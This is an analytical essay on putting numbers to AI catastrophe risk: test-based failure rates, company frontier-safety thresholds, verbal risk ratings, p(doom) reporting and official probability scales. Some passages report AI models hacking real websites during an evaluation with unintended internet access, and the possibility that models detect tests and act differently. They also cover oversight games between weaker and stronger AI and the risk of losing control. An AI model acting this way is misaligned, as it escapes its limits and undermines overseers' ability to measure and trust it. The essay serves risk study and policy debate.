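To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, one aeroplane would have to fly for over 340,000 years without that failure. Three million tests with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in a million per test, and a single failure in those tests would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

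The "95% confidence" means that if developers used the method on many models, the true rate would be at or below their bound at least 95% of the time. Turning this into a credence about this model requires a prior. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely should end up 95% sure that the rate is below about 3/n, but someone who already suspected the model should be less sure.

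A failure rate of one in a million requests may also be too high. At that rate, a model that receives a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

The tests have to resemble real use, which is difficult to achieve with AI models. Criminals look for requests that work where ordinary ones fail, and they can retry. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case three million tests without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

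Finally, a measured failure rate is accurate only if someone notices the failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an Anthropic evaluation in which AI had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Before that review, anyone who assumed the runs contained no incidents would have put the rate below one in 47,000. With the three incidents counted, the observed rate is one in 47,000, and the 95% upper bound is about one in 18,000.

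### Where four companies draw their lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover the most severe harms that the two companies' models might cause. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) serve a similar purpose. Each row of the table gives one threshold that a company has set.

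| Company | Example of a line | Numbers in it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or has dramatically sped up AI progress | Within five times the cost; twice the pace | None |
| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | A model's help to attackers with few or moderate resources adds severe expected harm | None | Implied by "expected", but not stated |
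| xAI | A model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | 5% of queries | None |

xAI's limit is a frequency that anyone with the test questions can measure. But it is the frequency of answers to forbidden questions, and most such answers harm nobody. It is also generous to a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 60 times has a 95% chance. A second xAI limit allows a model to be dishonest in up to half of its answers on a test of lying under pressure.

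Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company's staff would need at least a rough idea of how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed. The company gives no figure for how much expected harm counts as severe.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This quantifies the harm but not its likelihood. The company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as a stricter requirement than before. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify whether safeguards must stop 90% of attempts or 99.99%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response posted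 at the time, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly omit the level of assurance, which makes the framework less of a commitment.

It is also unclear how sure a company must be that a model has a capability before the threshold counts as crossed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That is a sensible way to place the burden of proof, but it doesn't specify a probability. Someone could be 2% or 90% confident that Astra has these capabilities and be unable to rule them out in either case.

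### Anthropic crosses a line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually specific. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, the earlier pace is ninefold growth a year in effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms. At twice that pace, two years' progress would happen in one, so effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

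The definition counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so whether the threshold is met can depend on a forecast. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress.

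Crossing a capability threshold needn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because a capability threshold serves as an early warning. If it had been a risk threshold, they would conflict unless it were so strict that even a low risk exceeded it.

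The company's response isn't tied to a probability either. Anthropic promises measures such as logging and analysing all critical AI development, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. When it postponed a new model by six weeks in late November, Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied" with safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Because he didn't name a number, outsiders can't check in January whether he should be satisfied.

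### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic rates risk in words. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Two months later it rated the risk of misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low". Anthropic (2026) says the reports containing these ratings "quantify risk", but the ratings only rank the models. They show that the company thinks the risk has risen, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold, or whether "low" means one in a million or one in fifty.

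The August argument has the form of a calculation. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic splits the risk by type of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. For each type,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic describes its risk estimates in words. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is widespread and unnoticed "very unlikely", and says it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean 0.1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.03% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance, about 67 times higher.

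The change from "very low" to "low" is easier to understand as a change in credence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that its claims imply a very low risk, but that it chose "only low due to increased uncertainty". Being less sure of an argument for a low risk can justify a higher estimate. Suppose the risk is one in 100,000 if the argument is sound and one in 100 if it is flawed. Someone who is 99% sure the argument is sound should put the risk at about one in 9,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the same point in 2010 about safety calculations for particle colliders.

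A rating can also be factually wrong when the company issues it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the company's February report. Anthropic revised its assessment after learning of the gap, which had been equally dangerous in February. The February rating therefore described Anthropic's confidence given the evidence it had, rather than measuring its models.

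METR (2026) judged that the February report's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Because that conclusion included no number, neither METR nor Anthropic could say how far apart their estimates were.

### From a test score to a yearly rate

Analysts can connect capabilities to harm by modelling each step between them. In an invented example, 1,000 criminal groups each try to attack a company's network twice a year. An attempt succeeds if the group gets in (20%), then spreads through the network (50%), then collects a ransom (10%). On average, 1% of attempts succeed, which is 20 successful attacks a year. If each causes $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

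A company then tests a new model, which solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises. The score doesn't measure crime directly, so the analysts ask experts how often groups would break in with the help of a model that scores 60%. If the experts answer 40%, expected damage doubles to $200 million. If they also expect AI to attract another 1,000 groups, it doubles again, to $400 million.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine such models of cyberattacks in 2025. They asked human experts, and AI models acting as experts, to translate scores on two hacking benchmarks into changes in the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer then drew repeatedly from the ranges of answers to produce a distribution for the total.

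The output is a rate, in dollars or attacks per year, with credences about how high it is. Analysts can later compare a cybercrime forecast with recorded losses, but they have almost nothing to compare a forecast of engineered epidemics with.

### Estimates of a yearly epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for credences of this kind in its 2025 study of biological risk. The 46 specialists gave a median of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. The institute also asked them to suppose that developers kept such models proprietary and guarded them against misuse, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen orders and customers. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

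Annual probabilities of 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% correspond to one epidemic in about 330, 67 and 250 years. If the rate stayed at 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic within a decade would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate. The experts didn't obtain these rates by counting past epidemics, since history offers at most a couple of cases. Scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The 1.5% is the median of 46 people's beliefs about how often such an epidemic would happen under conditions that did not seem to exist yet.

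The median expert didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had probably done so by April 2025. Anyone who had given both answers should then have moved from 0.3% towards 1.5%, though not necessarily all the way, because the higher figure assumed other abilities as well.

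If a regulator capped AI's addition to this risk at 0.2 percentage points a year, the study's medians would put unprotected models at 1.2 points, six times the limit, and protected models at 0.1, half the limit. An increase of 1.2 points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. But a regulator who used the medians this way would be treating 46 guesses like the measured failure rates of equipment such as pumps.

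### Should companies state a number?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2024 that companies should set risk thresholds. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They call such limits more principled than capability thresholds because people care about the harm itself. Nobody can justify where a capability threshold is set without first judging how much harm the capability would do.

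Using numbers also exposes trade-offs that would be hidden if a company called every small risk "low". A company that accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a major epidemic but spends heavily to prevent a one in a million chance of an equally bad cyberattack is probably spending its money in the wrong place.

Koessler and colleagues don't think today's risk estimates are good enough to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right to me for now, because a test can show fairly clearly that a model answers virology questions, but estimating the number of deaths that could result requires a chain of judgements.

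A numerical estimate can also give false comfort. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, asked what could justify the managers' figure. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The managers had given a specific frequency, but it mostly reflected their wish to keep flying.

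AI companies face a similar temptation, because the people who estimate the risk work for the company that wants to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review helps only if reviewers have access and independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic shared much more for METR's November review, and METR could disclose whether the company had used its right to redact.

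A limit must also specify whose risk it covers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk "acceptable", and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. In 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful rivals in the lead. That argument is reasonable, but it could also be used to excuse a large combined risk. If a hundred models each add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, every developer can truthfully call its own addition tiny, even though the total is about 1% a year.

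### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate, before building superintelligence, the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million.

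Compton's figure is the best-known risk threshold for the end of the world, but it may never have been a real estimate. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later insisted that igniting the atmosphere had been impossible. In any case, the physicists had a theory of how fast burning air would lose energy and could test parts of it in a laboratory.

Tegmark and three colleagues tried to supply something similar for AI in 2025. They studied games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one, and measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. When the stronger system was ahead by 400 Elo points, a chess-style measure of skill, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in the best of their four games and 9% in the worst. These rates are frequencies, but deriving a Compton constant from them requires assuming that controlling a superintelligence resembles winning these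 games, and how closely it does is a matter of opinion. Tegmark's own value for the constant, above 90%, is therefore a credence informed by frequencies.

The word "constant" is also unfortunate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. This is a good objection to treating a p(doom) as a fact of nature, but not to setting a limit on risk. Aviation regulators set limits precisely because manufacturers can change how often aeroplanes crash.

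### What Europe's code requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models.

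Signatories to the Code must estimate how probable and how severe each serious risk is, but they may do so in words instead of numbers. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid with percentage ranges and damage in euros.

Companies must also decide in advance what makes a risk acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. They define tiers for each risk based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be beyond any the company's model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. Each company chooses and justifies its own threshold, and the Code doesn't set a maximum probability. This makes the Code closer to a rule about capability thresholds than to the limit for airliners.

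OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to match its practices to the Code and California's frontier AI law, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The California law, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law sets numerical thresholds for the harm but leaves it to companies, and eventually courts, to decide how probable a "material" risk has to be.

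## How the numbers are used in public and policy debate

Few laws or company policies contain a probability of catastrophe, but one such probability made headlines around the world in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but wrote "I personally" when he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon's period ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while Hubinger's ends in September 2036.

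### How the figure changed

Several writers merged the two warnings. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed to Coxon a probability he hadn't stated and made Hubinger's deadline about six years earlier, although the article gave both men's deadlines correctly. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), kept the ten-year deadline but attributed the figure to Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gave the deadline as "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text. Shendruk (2026), who criticized the number in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later restated his claim as a more than 10% chance of destruction by 2030.

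If the risk were the same every year, moving a forecast's deadline from the end of 2030 to ten years from now would roughly double the probability. A 10% risk over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post doesn't contain. A reader who thinks proper safeguards are 50% likely and would remove the danger will halve the figure to 5%. If Hubinger had already allowed for safeguards, that reader has counted them twice. The phrase also suggests that somebody knows which safeguards would be enough, but Hubinger wrote in the same post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

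Other changes were smaller. The CBS News headline gave a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which literally describes AI's abilities rather than what will happen. Hubinger's own wording can also be read this way, though he almost certainly meant the event itself. Axios wrote that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which would also describe LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. These changes were avoidable. A BBC report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), kept the deadline, included Hubinger's view that current models pose a low risk, and pointed out that he hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone.

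### Hinton's car

Geoffrey Hinton supported the figure without claiming a method for it. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford quotes him. According to 凤凰网科技, he added that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%. These remarks can be consistent, since someone who can't choose between 5% and 30% may still have grounds for rejecting 1%. But Hinton's stated reason for the difficulty, that humanity has never faced a technology likely to become smarter than people, doesn't explain why 1% is too low, and the superforecasters in the XPT gave estimates below 1%.

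He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now expects it in perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, and over ten years it is about 1.05% a year, so the annual risk can triple while a speaker's stated figure stays at 10%.

That month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton answered in a Guardian interview, which 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports in Chinese. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

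Huang treated the 10% as a failed measurement, while Hinton offered it as a reason to act. Most people would also refuse the car at 1%, so Hinton's comparison doesn't need an exact number, but it also gives no support to 10% over 1%. If a speaker chooses a number to get people's attention, it may not be the speaker's credence, and a survey shouldn't average it with answers that are.

### "A hunch with a percent sign"

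Shendruk argues that in p(doom), the speaker's reputation stands in for a method. Jake Gold, a software engineer, makes a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He accepts that these figures are "subjective credences" and that stating them can help technical people compare beliefs. But he objects that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume that data or an established field supports it. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave the number out.

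Gold is probably right about many listeners, though he cites no study of them. Shendruk goes further and writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. Her evidence is a caution in the AI Impacts survey paper that experts often forecast badly, but that doesn't show that the public forecasts just as well. In Todd's comparison of recent AI forecasts, the public underestimated progress by more than AI experts did. Those forecasts were about AI's abilities, not extinction, but the result is a reason to give an expert's view some extra weight.

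Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People make them as small talk, to attract attention, to build a reputation, and sometimes to make better decisions, but even an accurate number may not help with a decision. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that completely believed Hubinger's 10% would know that the problem deserved a high priority, which is useful when several problems compete for one budget, but not whether to screen DNA orders, guard data centres or stop the training of larger models.

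Harford and Shendruk also say that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers, but neither gives evidence that it does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover the wars and pandemics that Harford has in mind, or how politicians use their limited time.

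### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument against using these forecasts in government policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities, and they are happy for companies and academics to use them. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and shouldn't rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, the people who would have used those models can ask why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an adequate answer unless the forecaster can justify it.

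Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that. One is induction from past cases, but AI extinction has no suitable reference class.

Another way to justify a probability is to deduce it from a theory. In one example, Sherlock Holmes announces that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts, one at a time, for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and of how governments will respond to it.

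The remaining forecasts rest on subjective judgement, where the forecaster gives no derivation and asks for trust on the basis of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections wouldn't make anyone credible about an alien landing. They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their answers differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events differ only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

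This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough to tell them apart. Far fewer would be needed if the questions were all about very rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 events should expect about three to happen. If the true probabilities are near one in a million, almost certainly none will, and that result is about 20 times as likely as it would be if 1% were right. A record can therefore show that someone overestimates rare events, but it couldn't show that they do the same when forecasting AI, so the point about elections and aliens still holds.

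Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how numbers mislead officials. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%, roughly a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist. Khan was reporting a credence, and they cite it as an example of confusion, not as the basis of any decision. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so they propose to "cut the charade of quantification."

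Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* develops this into a programme of resilience, meaning measures such as stronger cyber defences that limit damage whatever its cause.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A reader of the essay on forecasts pointed out that uncertainty also applies to the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, with no reference class and no accepted theory. It would be more consistent to look for policies that are useful whether the risk is small or large.

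A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people can't avoid judgements like these and do better to state them as numbers, because words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also let observers see who is repeatedly surprised, and forecasters can update them as news arrives. The manager gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus's community forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not attack.

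The example shows that a changing number can be more useful than many conflicting articles. But it concerns a war between states, with troop movements that anyone could follow and an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have useful skill on questions of this kind. The reply also doesn't really address their premise, because a government may be unable to explain a forecast to the people it restricts even when that forecast is the best available guide to what will happen.

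Another of the manager's examples contains a mistake. In it, someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at about one in a million and that of a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the first to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the probability of such an attack followed by catastrophe is already 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, ten times the supposed total for catastrophe. This supports the manager's case in one way, since nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the beliefs had been "tiny", "unlikely" and "small". It also supports the critics, because it shows that even people who work with forecasts have a poor feel for very small probabilities.

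Officials also cannot learn what a policy would achieve from a single p(doom), because it does not give separate estimates of the risk with and without that policy. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with asteroids and climate change. For asteroids, analysts can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For emissions, they can describe a world without climate policy. AI has no clear baseline of this kind, because even without regulation companies try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Forecasters can still estimate the risk with and without a specific law, so the reader went too far in concluding that a probabilistic approach is useless here.

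### How low should the bar be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) places the burden of proof on those who dismiss warnings about AI and extinction. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that called such warnings "fearmongering". His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argues that ignoring a true warning could mean losing everything, while taking a false one seriously would do much less harm, so dismissing a warning requires a far stronger case than heeding it.

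Price anticipates the objection that these probabilities aren't objective, and replies that the engineers who warned against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather had no large statistical trials to point to either. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested judgements. The comparison is helpful but generous to AI forecasts, because the engineers had designed the part in question and could describe how cold would make it fail. Price concedes that the expertise was unusually clear in that case.

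He offers commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude standard for acceptable risk. Like other aviation limits, this is a rate per unit of exposure, and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI.

A more serious worry is that the principle could justify too much, because if every tiny probability of a huge disaster deserves attention, anyone can demand action by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify those figures, so his answer assumes what they dispute. Without the numbers, the argument depends on the standing of the people giving the warning, many of whom are leading scientists in the field.

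The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price applies the emergency-room standard to AI warnings, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply the courtroom standard to AI restrictions. They can both be right, because taking a warning seriously and restricting AI in response are different decisions. Police can likewise open an investigation on evidence that wouldn't persuade a jury. Meeting a low standard of evidence is enough to justify hearings, research and compulsory incident reports. It isn't enough to justify a ban, which also requires an estimate of the ban's drawbacks and how much risk it would remove.

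### What Congress did

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists some of their proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders announced a coming bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026) puts Hubinger's figure just before the politicians' reactions, which gives the impression that it prompted them. But none of the politicians quoted mentioned a probability. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, said only that Washington should "wake up and take this seriously". The quotes therefore don't show which reading of the figure the politicians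 had in mind, or whether they would have reacted differently to 2%.

The figure's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events. Coxon's post, which contained no probability, reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight. AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, and other safety researchers had quit. The claim that the 10% influenced Congress is therefore an inference from timing. Solender found no decisions that followed. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, the House had four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were talking about 2027.

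Those who rejected the warning didn't argue about the number either. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) reports that President Trump said he wasn't worried about AI causing extinction and that losing the AI race would put the country in a very bad position. To weigh these dangers against each other, he would need at least a rough probability for each, and he gave neither. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. This treats a frightening forecast mainly as evidence about the person making it. That can be reasonable, since most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, but the same reasoning would also lead people to dismiss a correct warning. The same Democrat supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from having to study AI.

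### Numbers in official reports

A 2024 report by Gladstone AI for the US State Department included informal estimates from staff at leading AI companies of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects that year. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%. The report presented them as personal judgements and warned that they might be biased. It also recommended strict limits on the computing power used to train AI, which Congress did not enact, but nothing shows that its recommendations depended on those particular numbers. No such incident occurred in 2024, which was the likely outcome whether the chance was 4% or 20%.

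The International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 countries, describes the likelihood of loss of control in words rather than probabilities. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described some experts who consider the outcome implausible, others who consider it likely, and a group in between who think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition found that today's systems can't cause it, according to Axios. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has given a personal estimate of 20%. Leaving out such figures makes sense if the report is describing how experts' credences differ, because a single number would hide the disagreement.

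Britain's National Risk Register assigns many emergencies, including pandemics and power cuts, to probability bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gets no such band, so Britain has no official likelihood for an AI catastrophe.

### "A serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts have long warned people without numbers, as Gold advises, and the results have not been encouraging. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the deputy head of the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

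Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues resisted, and he called them the poets. US intelligence agencies now have a similar scale in a directive on analytic standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own. They don't match:

| Probability | US intelligence agencies | Climate panel |
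|---|---|---|
| 85% | very likely | likely |
| 15% | very unlikely | unlikely |
| 2% | almost no chance, or remote | extremely unlikely |
| 0.01% | below the scale, which starts at 1% | exceptionally unlikely |

Neither scale would work well for AI catastrophe. An official who read that human extinction within ten years was "very unlikely" might reasonably stop worrying, although the phrase covers probabilities from 5% to 20%. The climate panel's lowest term covers every probability up to 1%, so the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the college graduates' one in 30 million would get the same label.

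Readers don't always follow the definitions given for probability words. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports. Many took "very likely", which the panel defines as at least 90%, to mean well below that, even with the definitions available. Their answers were closer to the definitions when the sentence itself included the numerical range. Words may help people remember a number, but they don't convey it reliably on their own.

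### Likelihood and confidence

Both institutions also report how confident they are in an estimate, which a bare p(doom) leaves out. Under the American directive, analysts are to state their confidence in their sources and reasoning separately from the likelihood of the event, and may not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "Very unlikely" means something different with low confidence than with high confidence, just as Tom's 10% differs from Maya's.

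Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rate their confidence in a finding by how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. They usually attach a likelihood only when confidence is high. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would prevent any official p(doom), which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But the IPCC still reports on disasters that are poorly understood. In 2021 it said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. It marked this as low confidence and explained that the uncertainty came from how ice sheets behave. Coastal planners learned that the danger exists, why nobody can put a good number on it, and what research would help.

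Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study national security decisions, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with more information. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the evidence behind AI forecasts is weak and that opinions differ widely. The third part matters for timing, because a government can wait if new evidence will soon settle a question. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the 2023 study expected the answer to even their best question to close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030, so waiting for agreement doesn't look practical.

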